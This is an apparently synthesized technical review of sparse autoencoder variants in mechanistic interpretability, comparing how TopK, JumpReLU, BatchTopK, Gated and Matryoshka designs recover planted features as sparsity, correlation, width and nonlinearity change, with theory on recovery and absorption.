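# Which sparse autoencoder advantages survive changes in sparsity, correlation, width and nonlinearity of planted data

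## How planted-feature experiments work and what each sparse autoencoder variant claims

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It takes an activation vector, the list of numbers that a language model computes at one layer while processing a word or part of a word, and outputs a copy built as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to something a person can name, such as French text or an opening bracket, so that the list of active directions gives a readable description of the model's state. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that field, traces SAEs back to sparse coding, which neuroscientists used in the 1990s to break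 natural images into simple components.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small networks, which stored extra features when those features fired rarely, though with some interference. Principal component analysis and similar methods can't recover all the features, since they return at most as many directions as there are dimensions. An SAE can return many more. If only a few features are active at once, there may be just one way to write the vector as a sum of so few features, and the SAE relies on this to find them.

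Nobody can check the features an SAE finds in a language model against the true list, because nobody has that list. Researchers use proxies instead. They test whether the model still works when the SAE's copy replaces the original vector, whether people can describe what makes a latent (one hidden unit of the SAE) fire, or whether some latent predicts a label chosen in advance. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used the label test in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, but acknowledge that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) add in *SynthSAEBench* that the proxies are noisy enough to hide small differences between designs. When an SAE does badly on a language model, the cause may be the SAE itself, or the model may not store its features as directions.

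Planted-feature experiments avoid this problem by using artificial data. The experimenter chooses a list of feature directions, mixes them into artificial activation vectors, trains an SAE on the vectors alone, and compares the directions it learns with the planted ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their experiment a lower-bound test because a design that fails on data built to suit SAEs is unlikely to work on a real model. Success is weaker evidence, because nobody knows which settings of the artificial data resemble a language model. The experiments therefore need to vary these settings, and a design that beats its rivals in one setting but loses to them in another deserves little trust.

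### The generator and its four factors

Most of these experiments draw their data from one equation:

x = Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ + b

Here x is the artificial activation vector, with D dimensions, and each of the N planted directions dᵢ has length one. The coefficient cᵢ is the strength of feature i in a given input, and for most features it is usually zero. The offset b is the same for every input, and many experiments leave it out. The coefficient can be written as cᵢ = zᵢmᵢ, where zᵢ is a switch that equals 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, and mᵢ is the magnitude when the feature fires.

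Planted-feature experiments vary widely in scale. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) planted 16 features in 8 dimensions and switched on three per input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built the SynthSAEBench benchmark on the same equation, and its standard configuration has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active per input.

The probabilities pᵢ set the sparsity of the data, and their sum is the true L0, the average number of planted features active per input. Their spread also matters, because an SAE can miss a very rare feature with little increase in average reconstruction error. In SynthSAEBench, the pᵢ follow a power law, from 0.4 for the most common feature to 0.0005 for the rarest, which appears in about one of every 2,000 inputs. An experiment with equal pᵢ doesn't test whether an SAE learns features that are much rarer than the others.

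The standard way to correlate the switches is to draw a vector of Gaussian numbers g with a chosen correlation matrix and turn feature i on when gᵢ exceeds a cutoff. The cutoff depends only on pᵢ, so the experimenter can make features fire together more often without making any of them more frequent. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* uses an early version of this generator, with correlated switches and unequal frequencies. Hierarchy is an extreme case of correlation, in which a child feature ("comma") can fire only when its parent ("punctuation mark") does. Imposing that rule on existing switches makes the children rarer, which also changes sparsity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore divide each child's initial probability by its parent's, which roughly restores the intended rate.

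Width involves two ratios, and papers do not always separate them. The first, N relative to D, determines how much the planted directions overlap. For random directions, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso derive that the average cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour is about √(ln N / D). From their 16,384 features, increasing N a hundredfold would raise this overlap by about a fifth, while halving D would raise it by about two fifths. The second ratio compares N with L, the number of latents in the SAE. Small experiments usually set L equal to N. SynthSAEBench recommends an L of 4,096, a quarter of the number of planted features, on the grounds that SAEs for language models are probably too narrow as well. An SAE this narrow can't give every feature its own latent, so some features must share a latent or go unrepresented.

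Nonlinear data violates the equation's assumption that feature i always moves x along the same straight line. Some concepts may not fit that assumption. Days of the week, for instance, could lie on a circle, so that one feature occupies a curve in two dimensions and a point on that curve replaces the product cᵢdᵢ. Then there is no single dᵢ for a latent to match, and most of the measures below are no longer well defined.

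Experiments can also vary the distribution of the magnitudes mᵢ, but most do not. The distribution can matter because a feature whose strength varies widely is sometimes too weak to distinguish from other features' overlap with it.

### The basic autoencoder and its L1 penalty

An SAE with L latents computes

f = σ(Ex + e)  and  x̂ = Wf + w

The encoder matrix E and the offsets e turn the input into L numbers, the pre-activations. The function σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder then adds up the columns of W, weighted by what remains in f. If all goes well, the columns of W match the planted dᵢ in some order and the entries of f match the cᵢ. Nothing in the training asks for this directly. The loss is

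‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

where the first term is the reconstruction error, S is a penalty on using many latents, and λ sets the price.

In the standard SAE, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and S is the L1 norm, the plain sum of the entries of f. The quantity one would like to penalise is the number of active latents, L0. But that number does not change when the weights move slightly, so it gives gradient descent nothing to follow. The L1 norm has a usable slope, and its defect is that it charges for the size of an activation as well as for its presence. (It also invites a cheat, in which f shrinks and the columns of W grow to compensate. Trainers block it by fixing the columns at length one.)

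Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrate the effect of the sparsity penalty with a single feature of strength 1 and a single latent that already points in the right direction. If f is the latent's activation and λ is the penalty's weight, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the SAE outputs 1/2 even though it could reconstruct the feature perfectly, an error called shrinkage. For a feature of strength c, the minimum is at c − λ/2, so the SAE drops any feature weaker than λ/2.

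### What the later variants changed

Five alternatives appeared between April 2024 and March 2025. The papers introducing them evaluated them mainly on language models that are now old, especially GPT-2 and the Gemma family, and mostly by the trade-off between reconstruction quality and L0. The comparison has to hold L0 fixed because an SAE that can use more latents per input can nearly always reconstruct better.

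The Gated SAE, from Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, splits the encoder into two paths. One turns a latent on when its pre-activation is positive, the other estimates the latent's magnitude, and the encoder outputs the product of the two. Both paths use the same weight directions and differ only in scale and offset, so the second path adds few parameters. The L1 penalty applies only to the gating path, so it no longer shrinks the magnitudes. Because the on/off gate passes no gradient, the loss includes an extra term that penalizes errors in reconstructing x from the positive gate pre-activations alone, using a frozen copy of the decoder.

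On models of up to 7 billion parameters, this method removed shrinkage, and at many sites it needed about half as many active latents to reach the same fidelity. Its training steps take up to 50% more computation, but the comparison was reasonably fair because the standard SAEs were given 50% more latents. More relevant to planted data than the main result is a check in which the team froze a standard SAE's directions and relearned only the magnitudes. This removed the shrinkage but produced only a small part of the gain. The rest presumably came from better directions, though we can't check in a language model whether they are closer to the true ones.

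TopK, which Gao and colleagues at OpenAI adapted from earlier work on image data, drops the L1 penalty. The encoder computes all L pre-activations, keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero, and the loss is reconstruction error alone. This removes shrinkage because nothing pushes the surviving values down. It also lets one set L0 directly instead of searching over λ, as the L1 method requires. They reported better reconstruction than ReLU at a given L0, by a margin that grew with width, and roughly the same reconstruction error as Gated. They also addressed dead latents, which never fire and so waste capacity. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died. The team initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. With these changes, only 7% of latents were dead in an SAE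 with 16 million.

Gao and colleagues also warned that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by covering the space densely with latents, yet have no interesting structure. A better reconstruction trade-off, the metric they used, is therefore not in itself evidence that an SAE has found features.

JumpReLU keeps the ordinary encoder and gives each latent j a learned threshold θⱼ. Pre-activations above θⱼ pass through unchanged, and those below it become zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple picture to explain why the threshold is needed. A latent's pre-activation is high when its feature is present and low, but not always negative, when the feature is absent. ReLU lets the small positive values through as false positives. Lowering the offset would remove them, but it would also lower every correct value by the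 same amount. A separate threshold removes the false positives without changing the correct values.

JumpReLU penalizes the L0 count itself, which requires an estimated gradient for training. The loss on a single input has zero gradient with respect to the threshold θⱼ, but the average loss over many inputs does change with θⱼ, because a slightly higher threshold switches the latent off on the few inputs whose pre-activation lay just above it. The method estimates this effect from the inputs whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed at least as well as TopK at a given L0, often slightly better, and consistently better than Gated. The JumpReLU paper calls the method "a mild improvement" and notes that nearly all its evidence comes from one model. It also reports that JumpReLU has more latents that fire on over 10% of inputs than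 Gated SAEs do, though these were always a tiny fraction of the total.

TopK uses the same number of latents, k, on every input. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes this by keeping the n × k largest activations across a batch of n inputs. The average stays at k, but in practice individual inputs used from one to over 80 latents. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch selection so that an input's code doesn't depend on the other inputs. A trained BatchTopK SAE is thus a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold shared by all latents, so the two should behave similarly. BatchTopK reconstructed better than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. It also beat JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma 2 2B, it had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every k, but it degraded the model's predictions less only at the smallest, k = 16.

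Matryoshka SAEs are designed to reduce a different fault, called absorption. For example, "comma" is a child of the parent feature "punctuation mark". If each feature has its own latent, a comma activates both. But if the comma latent's direction also contains the punctuation direction, the punctuation latent can stay inactive on commas, which lowers L0 and leaves the reconstruction equally good. Every sparsity rule described so far therefore favours absorption. A wider SAE has room for more such specialised latents, so absorption tends to increase with width.

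Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the loss to remove the reward. They chose a series of nested sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < L and required the first m₁ latents to reconstruct the input on their own, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full set. The loss is the sum of all these errors:

Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ uses only the first m latents. Suppose the punctuation latent lies in the first group and the comma latent in a later one. The first group then has to reconstruct commas without the comma latent, and it does this best if the punctuation latent fires on them. The argument depends on parents landing in earlier groups than their children. They tend to, since a general feature reduces the error on more inputs, but nothing guarantees it.

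The paper first tested this on planted data, using a tree of features in 20 dimensions and SAEs with 20 latents each. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the tree almost exactly, while the standard SAE merged parent features with their children. In the next test, on Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 40, the absorption score was 0.05 for Matryoshka and 0.49 for BatchTopK. However, Matryoshka explained less of the variance (70% against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nested loss still does not ensure that two training runs learn the same features.

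Other designs change the encoder more radically. The Matching Pursuit SAEs in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) pick latents one at a time, subtracting each contribution before choosing the next. SpaDE activates latents according to the input's distance from learned points. According to Barez and colleagues, the standard L1 SAE served mainly as a baseline by November 2026. They add that other SAEs beat it partly because the L1 penalty shrinks its activations, and that this part of their advantage is little evidence of the quality of their directions.

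### Four measures that can disagree

Explained variance is 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / Var(x), the share of the data's variance that the reconstruction captures. Researchers can compute it without knowing the planted features, so they can also use it on language models. The other three measures compare the SAE with the planted ground truth.

Threshold recovery is the share of planted features whose absolute cosine similarity with at least one decoder direction exceeds a cutoff, such as 0.9. It is easy to understand but sensitive to the cutoff, so a recovery figure reported without its cutoff is hard to use.

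The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) avoids the cutoff. Song and colleagues pair latents with planted features one to one, choose the pairing that makes the total similarity as large as possible, and average:

MCC = (1 / min(L, N)) · Σ |cos(wⱼ, dᵢ)| over the matched pairs

where wⱼ is the decoder direction of latent j. Because the pairing is one to one, two features can't both take credit for the same latent. Conjecture's older measure, the mean max cosine similarity, allows that. The division by min(L, N) has a consequence that is easy to miss. With 4,096 latents and 16,384 planted features, an SAE could score a perfect 1 while three quarters of the features were absent from it.

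F1 measures how well a latent's firings coincide with its matched feature, without scoring the latent's direction. Precision is the share of a latent's firings on which its matched feature was present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fired. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), averaged over latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each latent to the planted feature nearest in direction, while *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes matching each latent to the feature that correlates best with it.

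A made-up example shows how much these can differ. It has three planted features at right angles to one another, each with strength 1 whenever it fires. "Punctuation" is present in 40% of inputs, "comma" in 30% (always together with punctuation), and "French" in 20%, so the true L0 is 0.9. The example compares three SAEs with three latents each.

- The absorbing SAE has a comma latent that points halfway between punctuation and comma, and its punctuation latent is silent on commas.
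- The shrinking SAE has every direction and every firing right but outputs half the correct magnitude, with a decoder offset that corrects the average.
- The leaky SAE is perfect except that its French latent also gives a faint output of 0.01 on every input without French.

| SAE | Explained variance | L0 | Recovered at cosine 0.9 | MCC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbing | 100% | 0.6 | 2 of 3 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
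| Shrinking | 75% | 0.9 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Leaky | just under 100% | 1.7 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The absorbing SAE is the sparsest of the three and has the highest explained variance, so it beats the other two on the trade-off that most of the variant papers used, but it has the worst MCC. Its punctuation latent fires on only 10 of every 40 occurrences, which gives a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4. Averaging over three latents partly hides this failure. The leaky SAE has perfect directions but the lowest F1, because its French latent is always on and has a precision of only 0.2.

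*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) found that three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of planted features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Conjecture's first experiments had already shown good reconstruction with poor recovery when the L1 penalty was too weak.

Chance alone can produce a respectable MCC when D is small. Sixteen random directions in 8 dimensions would reach an MCC of roughly 0.6 against sixteen random planted features, whereas in 768 dimensions the chance level is no more than about 0.15. In the 8-dimensional test by Song and colleagues, TopK scored 0.97 and the standard SAE scored 0.63, so the standard SAE probably did little better than chance.

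The name "MCC" also covers two different quantities. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) computes an MCC from the correlation between a latent's activations and a concept's values over a dataset, without using directions. That version can change when only the data change. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) works out a case with three true factors, two of which the learned representation mixes together. The score is (1 + 2√((1 + ρ)/2)) / 3, where ρ is the correlation between the two mixed factors. It rises from 0.80 at ρ = 0 to 0.91 at ρ = 0.5 and approaches 1 as ρ does, even though the mixing stays the same. In an experiment that varies correlation, this would make an SAE appear to improve under harder conditions. The version based on directions has no built-in dependence on ρ, and "MCC" means that version from here on.

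### When an advantage counts as persistent

In the comparisons that follow, an advantage is persistent if the same variant still leads on the same measure after we change one factor of the data generator, with tuning kept fair. The size of the lead may change.

Using the same measure throughout prevents a common mistake, in which one paper reports a win on explained variance, another reports a win on F1, and readers think the two results confirm each other. Changing one factor at a time takes care because a single setting can affect several factors. A deeper hierarchy also makes features rarer unless the experimenter corrects for it, and a smaller D both increases overlap and shrinks the SAE.

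Fair tuning is the condition that experiments most often fail to meet, usually because of how they set L0. Song and colleagues set k in their TopK SAE to the true number of active features. That number is not available for a language model, and an L1 SAE has no setting that accepts it directly. In the Matryoshka tree experiment, a controller steered training towards the true L0 of about 1.23, and the paper lists that controller among the components specific to the Matryoshka SAE. Both results may well hold under fair tuning, but these experiments don't separate the benefit of the design from the benefit of knowing the true L0.

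Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deal with this by adjusting λ during training until the L1 and JumpReLU SAEs reach the same L0 as the others. When they make all the planted features rarer, they lower the target L0 in proportion. Two variants may perform best at different L0 values, so comparing them at several values is safer than comparing them at one. The number of latents and the amount of training data should also match, or differ for a stated reason, as in the Gated comparison. Scores also vary with random initialisation, so if the gap between two variants is no larger than the gap between repeated runs of one of them, the comparison doesn't show that either is better.

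## What theory predicts about recovery

When every SAE variant does badly in some setting, perhaps no method could have recovered the planted features from that data. Theory offers a rough test of whether recovery was possible. There are also theorems about SAEs themselves, but most planted-feature experiments don't meet their narrow assumptions, and none of them predicts whether TopK, JumpReLU or Matryoshka should perform best.

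### When recovery is possible at all

Suppose that K of the N planted features are active in an input with D dimensions, and that we already know all N directions. We still have to find out which K are active and how strongly. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, says that this is possible with high probability if

D > C · K ln(N/K)

where C is a constant. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, use this condition to mark which artificial datasets are solvable in principle. K ln(N/K) is roughly the logarithm of the number of ways to choose K features from N, so more possible combinations call for more dimensions. Three experiments that come up later have these values:

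| Planted features (N) | Active features (K) | Dimensions (D) | K ln(N/K) | D divided by K ln(N/K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 8 | 64 | 28 | 2.3 |
| 3,200 | 20 | 100 | 102 | 1.0 |
| 16,384 | 34 | 768 | 210 | 3.7 |

The first row is the setting in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026), and the last is SynthSAEBench. The theory does not specify C, so the final column can only rank the settings. The middle setting would just miss the condition if C were 1, and only SynthSAEBench would meet it if C were 3. A poor result with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions may therefore be due more to the data than to the SAE. K can also be an average, in which case inputs with more active features than usual are harder than the table suggests.

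The condition also assumes that the directions are well spread out. The usual requirement is the restricted isometry property, which says that for any code z with few enough non-zero entries,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

with δ below 1. To see why this helps, suppose two different codes, each with K active features, produced the same x. Their difference would have at most 2K non-zero entries and would produce the zero vector, which the left-hand inequality forbids. So if the property holds for 2K features, each input has only one explanation in terms of K features.

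Nobody can check every combination when N is large. A simpler guarantee needs only μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. If (2K − 1)μ < 1, any 2K directions are linearly independent and the explanation is again unique. This guarantee is very conservative. In SynthSAEBench, directions overlap with their nearest neighbour by about 0.11, so the guarantee covers at most five active features, while the average input has 34. Random directions usually satisfy the isometry property when D is large enough, and most planted-feature experiments rely on that. There is no such assurance for the directions in language models. Barez and colleagues call the ambiguity a stubborn problem for SAEs, though they see promise in fine-tuning the language model around a fixed SAE until the model's activations are sparse sums of that SAE's directions.

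### When the directions also have to be learned

An SAE has to learn the list of directions, and the compressed-sensing condition doesn't cover that step. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, study this harder problem by asking whether two training runs on the same data must agree. Reliable recovery requires agreement, since two different answers can't both be right, but agreement doesn't guarantee recovery because both runs can make the same mistake.

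Their first theorem shows that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents, so even perfectly stable directions don't guarantee stable codes. The second theorem gives three conditions under which both the directions and the codes nearly agree, up to order and sign. Both runs must reconstruct almost perfectly. The isometry property must hold for the combinations of latents that actually occur, which is much easier to check than whether it holds for all combinations. The active sets must also vary enough that, for every latent, some pair of inputs shares that latent and no other.

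Hierarchy breaks this last condition. If "comma" never fires without "punctuation mark", any two inputs that share the comma latent also share the punctuation latent. The theorem therefore does not cover an SAE that recovers the hierarchy correctly. It also does not rule out absorption, because an SAE with a separate comma latent and a punctuation latent that does not fire on commas could still meet the condition.

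Nelson and colleagues also tested two of these conditions on 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. TopK's directions were about as well spread as those of AbsTopK, a variant that keeps the k activations largest in absolute value and lets them be negative, but the average matched cosine between two runs was 0.61 for TopK and 0.94 for AbsTopK. The theorem doesn't apply to TopK here because it reconstructed poorly, with an error of 0.45 on inputs of length one. However, the test put TopK at a disadvantage. The generator gave every feature both positive and negative strengths, and a TopK latent can only output positive ones, so TopK would have needed 8,192 latents and had 4,096. A generator with only positive strengths, like that of SynthSAEBench, would remove this disadvantage. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model from 2023, AbsTopK was still more stable than TopK (0.87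 against 0.81) but reconstructed slightly worse.

### Full recovery at extreme sparsity

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which an SAE recovers the planted features exactly, including their strengths. Its simplified SAE uses the same weights for encoder and decoder, has no offsets or sparsity penalty, and has at least as many latents as there are features. All features fire independently with the same probability p, and no two planted directions have a positive cosine. Under these assumptions, as p approaches zero, the planted directions minimise the loss and the latents output the true strengths. The paper also states a theorem that this solution is unique, up to order, when the numbers of latents and features are equal, but the written proof works through only two perpendicular features before extending the claim to all cases.

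When p is tiny, nearly every non-empty input contains only one feature. That feature's latent receives the feature's full strength, every other latent receives zero or less, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero.

This argument requires inputs with two or more features to be rare enough to ignore, so the true L0, which is Np, must be far below 1. In SynthSAEBench it is 34. The condition on the cosines also limits the number of features. At most 2D directions in D dimensions can all be at right angles or wider to one another (the D axes and their opposites are an example), so the theorem can't cover more than 1,536 features in 768 dimensions. The paper's own test had 200 features in 20 dimensions, which is five times the limit unless the small network that produced the directions left most of the features out. As the data became sparser, each latent responded to fewer planted features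 on average. This fits the theorem's general conclusion, but the test didn't measure recovery under the conditions the theorem assumes.

Cui and colleagues show how an SAE with perfect directions can still output the wrong code at ordinary sparsity. Take three features in two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third nearly cancel, so the input is (0.5, 0.2) and the latents output 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The reconstruction is exact, but the code gives the second feature, which is the strongest, a lower value than the first and misses the third entirely. No encoder could do better on this input, because many pairs of strengths for the second and third features produce the same 0.2. The MCC would still be 1, because the directions are right.

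The paper generalises this to features arranged in opposite pairs or regular polygons, claiming that the planted directions minimise the loss at any sparsity. This is right for opposite pairs, but it appears to be wrong as stated for three directions at 120 degrees, because the reconstruction is too short whenever two latents fire together, and slightly longer weights would reduce the loss. Longer weights don't change the directions, so the lesson about faulty codes still holds.

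The proposed remedy starts from the gap between the loss that training minimises and the error in the code. With r for the vector of errors in the strengths and G for the matrix whose columns are the planted directions, the two are related by

reconstruction error − code error = rᵀ(GᵀG − I)r

In the example, the second and third latents are each 0.8 too low, so the code error is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. The two errors point in opposite directions and cancel in the reconstruction, which makes the right-hand side −1.28. Cui and colleagues try to shrink this gap by giving less weight in the reconstruction error to those of the D coordinates that many features share. G is unknown in practice, so they use variance as a proxy and give high-variance coordinates more weight. On the 20-dimensional data, this reduced the code error when features fired often and left the reconstruction about as good as before.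 It also raised automatic interpretability scores by 3.8 percentage points on average across the layers of Pythia-160M.

Reweighting can help only if some coordinates are less mixed than others. When a generator draws its directions at random, each coordinate contains a little of almost every feature, so the variances, and therefore the weights, are nearly equal. I therefore expect reweighting to help little on most of the planted data in later experiments.

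### Solutions in which training can get stuck

Even if the best solution is the right one, training may not find it. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) analyses SAEs with separate encoder and decoder weights, again without offsets. The results cover any activation function that either passes a value unchanged or sets it to zero, including ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK. The analysis therefore gives no reason to prefer one of these to another.

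They first replace the loss with a sum over inputs that contain one feature each, then fix which features activate which latents. Within the region where that pattern holds, the loss is convex in either the encoder or the decoder when the other is fixed, but it need not be convex in both together. They call this structure piecewise biconvex. It allows "partial minima", where changing only the encoder or only the decoder within the region doesn't reduce the loss.

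Their example has two perpendicular features of equal strength and two latents. The first latent fires on both features and reconstructs each as (1/2, 1/2), while the second is dead. The total loss is 1, but it would be 0 if each feature had its own latent. Training can't improve the first latent, since a single linear unit captures at most half the variance of two equally strong perpendicular features, and the dead latent receives no gradient. More generally, the theorem shows that if there are at least as many latents as features, and some encoder can divide the features among latents so that at least one latent fires on several, then a partial minimum with that division exists. This is a reason to revive dead latents, as Gao and colleagues do with their auxiliary loss, but it doesn't establish how often training ends at such a minimum.

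A second problem arises when L exceeds N. Zero loss requires only that each feature is reconstructed correctly when it appears alone, and two latents can do this together by pointing to either side of it. Some solutions therefore reconstruct these inputs perfectly without recovering any of the features. Tang and colleagues also argue that hierarchy makes absorption-like divisions possible, where one latent represents a single dog breed and another covers the remaining breeds. However, they show only that such divisions are possible, and their simplified loss leaves out inputs where a parent and child fire together.

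The error bound for this simplification is also weak. The paper requires p ≤ 1/N and bounds the approximation error by N²p²B, where B is the largest possible reconstruction error. At p = 1/N the bound equals B, so it is uninformative. The synthetic test has 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and p = 0.01, ten times the permitted maximum, so it can illustrate the theory but can't confirm it. The data is easy by the compressed-sensing standard, since K ln(N/K) is about 46, far below the 768 dimensions available.

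Each SAE had 16,000 latents. Tang and colleagues counted a feature as recovered if some latent's encoder weights had a cosine above 0.95 with it:

| Variant | p = 0.005 (true L0 = 5) | p = 0.01 (true L0 = 10) | p = 0.1 (true L0 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 11.8% | 0% | 0% |
| TopK | 82.2% | 84.9% | 98.8% |
| BatchTopK | 80.5% | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Matryoshka | 79.3% | 83.7% | 99.7% |

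The paper labels these columns as the probability that a feature is inactive, but that must be a mistake, since the middle column repeats the main experiment, where features fire 1% of the time. With the labels corrected, the three best variants recovered the most features on the densest data, which is the opposite of what the theory suggests. The paper also mentions a drop at p = 0.05 but gives no figures for it. The choice of k is the most likely explanation. In a separate test, TopK recovered every feature at k = 32, 94% at k = 64 and 87% at k = 128. If the true L0 was 10 in that test too, setting k far above it reduces recovery, and a large fixed k would suit data with 100 active features much better.

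TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka stayed ahead of ReLU and JumpReLU at every firing rate in the table, and as the maximum overlap between directions varied from 0.05 to 0.5. I wouldn't put much weight on the size of that lead, because the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had barely learned anything at p = 0.01. Their average best cosines were 0.21 and 0.24, while 16,000 random directions would score about 0.15. Their training settings may have been bad for this data. Among the other three, Matryoshka came last at the two lower rates and first at the highest.

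Tang and colleagues' remedy is feature anchoring, which pulls some latents towards directions known in advance. With 100 anchors, recovery of the other features at p = 0.01 rose by about 3 to 5 points for these three variants. To use it on a language model, someone would first have to supply the known directions.

### Why merging a parent with its child is cheaper

So far the right solution has at least been among the best available. With hierarchy and an L1 penalty, it isn't. Take two perpendicular directions of length one, d₁ for the parent and d₂ for the child. Each has strength 1 when active, and the child never fires without the parent. The SAE therefore sees only two kinds of non-empty input, d₁ and d₁ + d₂. Compare two dictionaries, each with two latents:

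| Input | Separate latents: d₁ and d₂ | Merged: d₁ and (d₁ + d₂)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | λ | λ |
| Parent and child | 2λ | √2 λ ≈ 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries can reconstruct both inputs exactly, so only the penalty differs. On a joint input, the separate latents each output 1, for an L1 norm of 2. The merged latent points along the diagonal and outputs the diagonal's length, √2. The merged dictionary's penalty is therefore 0.59λ lower on every joint input and no higher on any other input. Shrinkage changes these numbers but not the ranking of the two dictionaries, at least for λ below 2, the value at which the penalty would switch off a single feature altogether. Plascencia reports that the MAIS research agenda, a list of open problems about superposition, proves that the merged dictionary is the global optimum for this two-feature case.

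This is the absorption of the earlier comma example, and the merged latent has a cosine of only 0.71 with the child's planted direction.

The result depends on the child never firing alone. If the child does fire alone, the merged dictionary can't reconstruct it exactly, because that would require subtracting the parent and latents can't be negative. Merging then increases reconstruction error, so it lowers the total loss only if the child is rarely alone or λ is large. A third latent would not remove the incentive to merge. With d₁, d₂ and the diagonal all available, using the diagonal for a joint input gives the smallest L1 penalty, even if the two features are independent. We therefore shouldn't expect extra width alone to prevent merging under an L1 penalty.

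TopK has no sparsity penalty, so whether its loss favors merging depends on k. With k = 2 in this example, both dictionaries reconstruct everything and the loss favors neither. With k = 1, separate latents must drop one feature from every joint input, while a merged latent reconstructs both. In data with many features, a merged latent also frees a slot for another feature, so the loss should favor merging most strongly when k is below the true L0. For Matryoshka, suppose the first group contains a single latent and the child accompanies the parent half the time. The single direction that best reconstructs both inputs has a cosine of 0.85 with the parent because it leans towards the child. The nested loss that discourages absorption can thus introduce some mixing, called hedging.

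*Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) makes a similar loss comparison for a concept that has one direction in one kind of data and a different direction in another. With separate latents, the penalty is 2λ. With a shared latent halfway between them, the loss is 1 − ρ + λ√(1 + ρ), where ρ is the cosine between the two directions. Here merging does reduce accuracy, so it lowers the total loss only when λ is above a threshold, which is 1 for perpendicular directions and 0.16 at ρ = 0.9.

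These calculations all describe the best possible solution, which a trained SAE may not reach. They assume the ideal code for each input, but an SAE computes its code in a single step, and O'Neill and colleagues prove that such an encoder can't recover every sparse code even when compressed sensing can. They also cover only two features with fixed strengths. If strengths vary, as in Plascencia's generator, the child is sometimes stronger than the parent, and the merged dictionary can no longer reconstruct those inputs exactly. Gradient descent may also stop before reaching the optimum, as in Tang and colleagues' example. Plascencia's trained SAEs contained no merges by a strict definition, even when every child depended on its parent.

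Older theorems cover autoencoder training. O'Neill and colleagues explain that these theorems typically assume randomly drawn codes and an encoder that starts close to the planted directions, and then show that the encoder finds the active features with high probability. An SAE trained from a random start does not meet the second assumption.

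## Small experiments that change one factor at a time

The calculations so far compare solutions without training an SAE. Small experiments show which solutions training reaches, and they plant only two to fifty features, so an experimenter can inspect every latent. Most of the experiments below also plant features at right angles, so overlap between features can't explain why an SAE gets a direction wrong.

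### Too few latents

The smallest case has two features and one latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, planted two perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions, each with strength 1, and trained an L1 SAE with a single latent. Ideally the latent would represent the first feature, which fires on 25% of inputs, and ignore the second. They then varied how the second feature depends on the first. The correlations in this table follow from their firing rates:

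| Relation | Second feature's rate when the first is on | Rate when the first is off | Correlation | What the latent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | The first feature alone |
| Hierarchy | 20% | 0% | 0.40 | The first plus some of the second |
| Positive | 20% | 10% | 0.13 | The first plus some of the second, unless the penalty is high |
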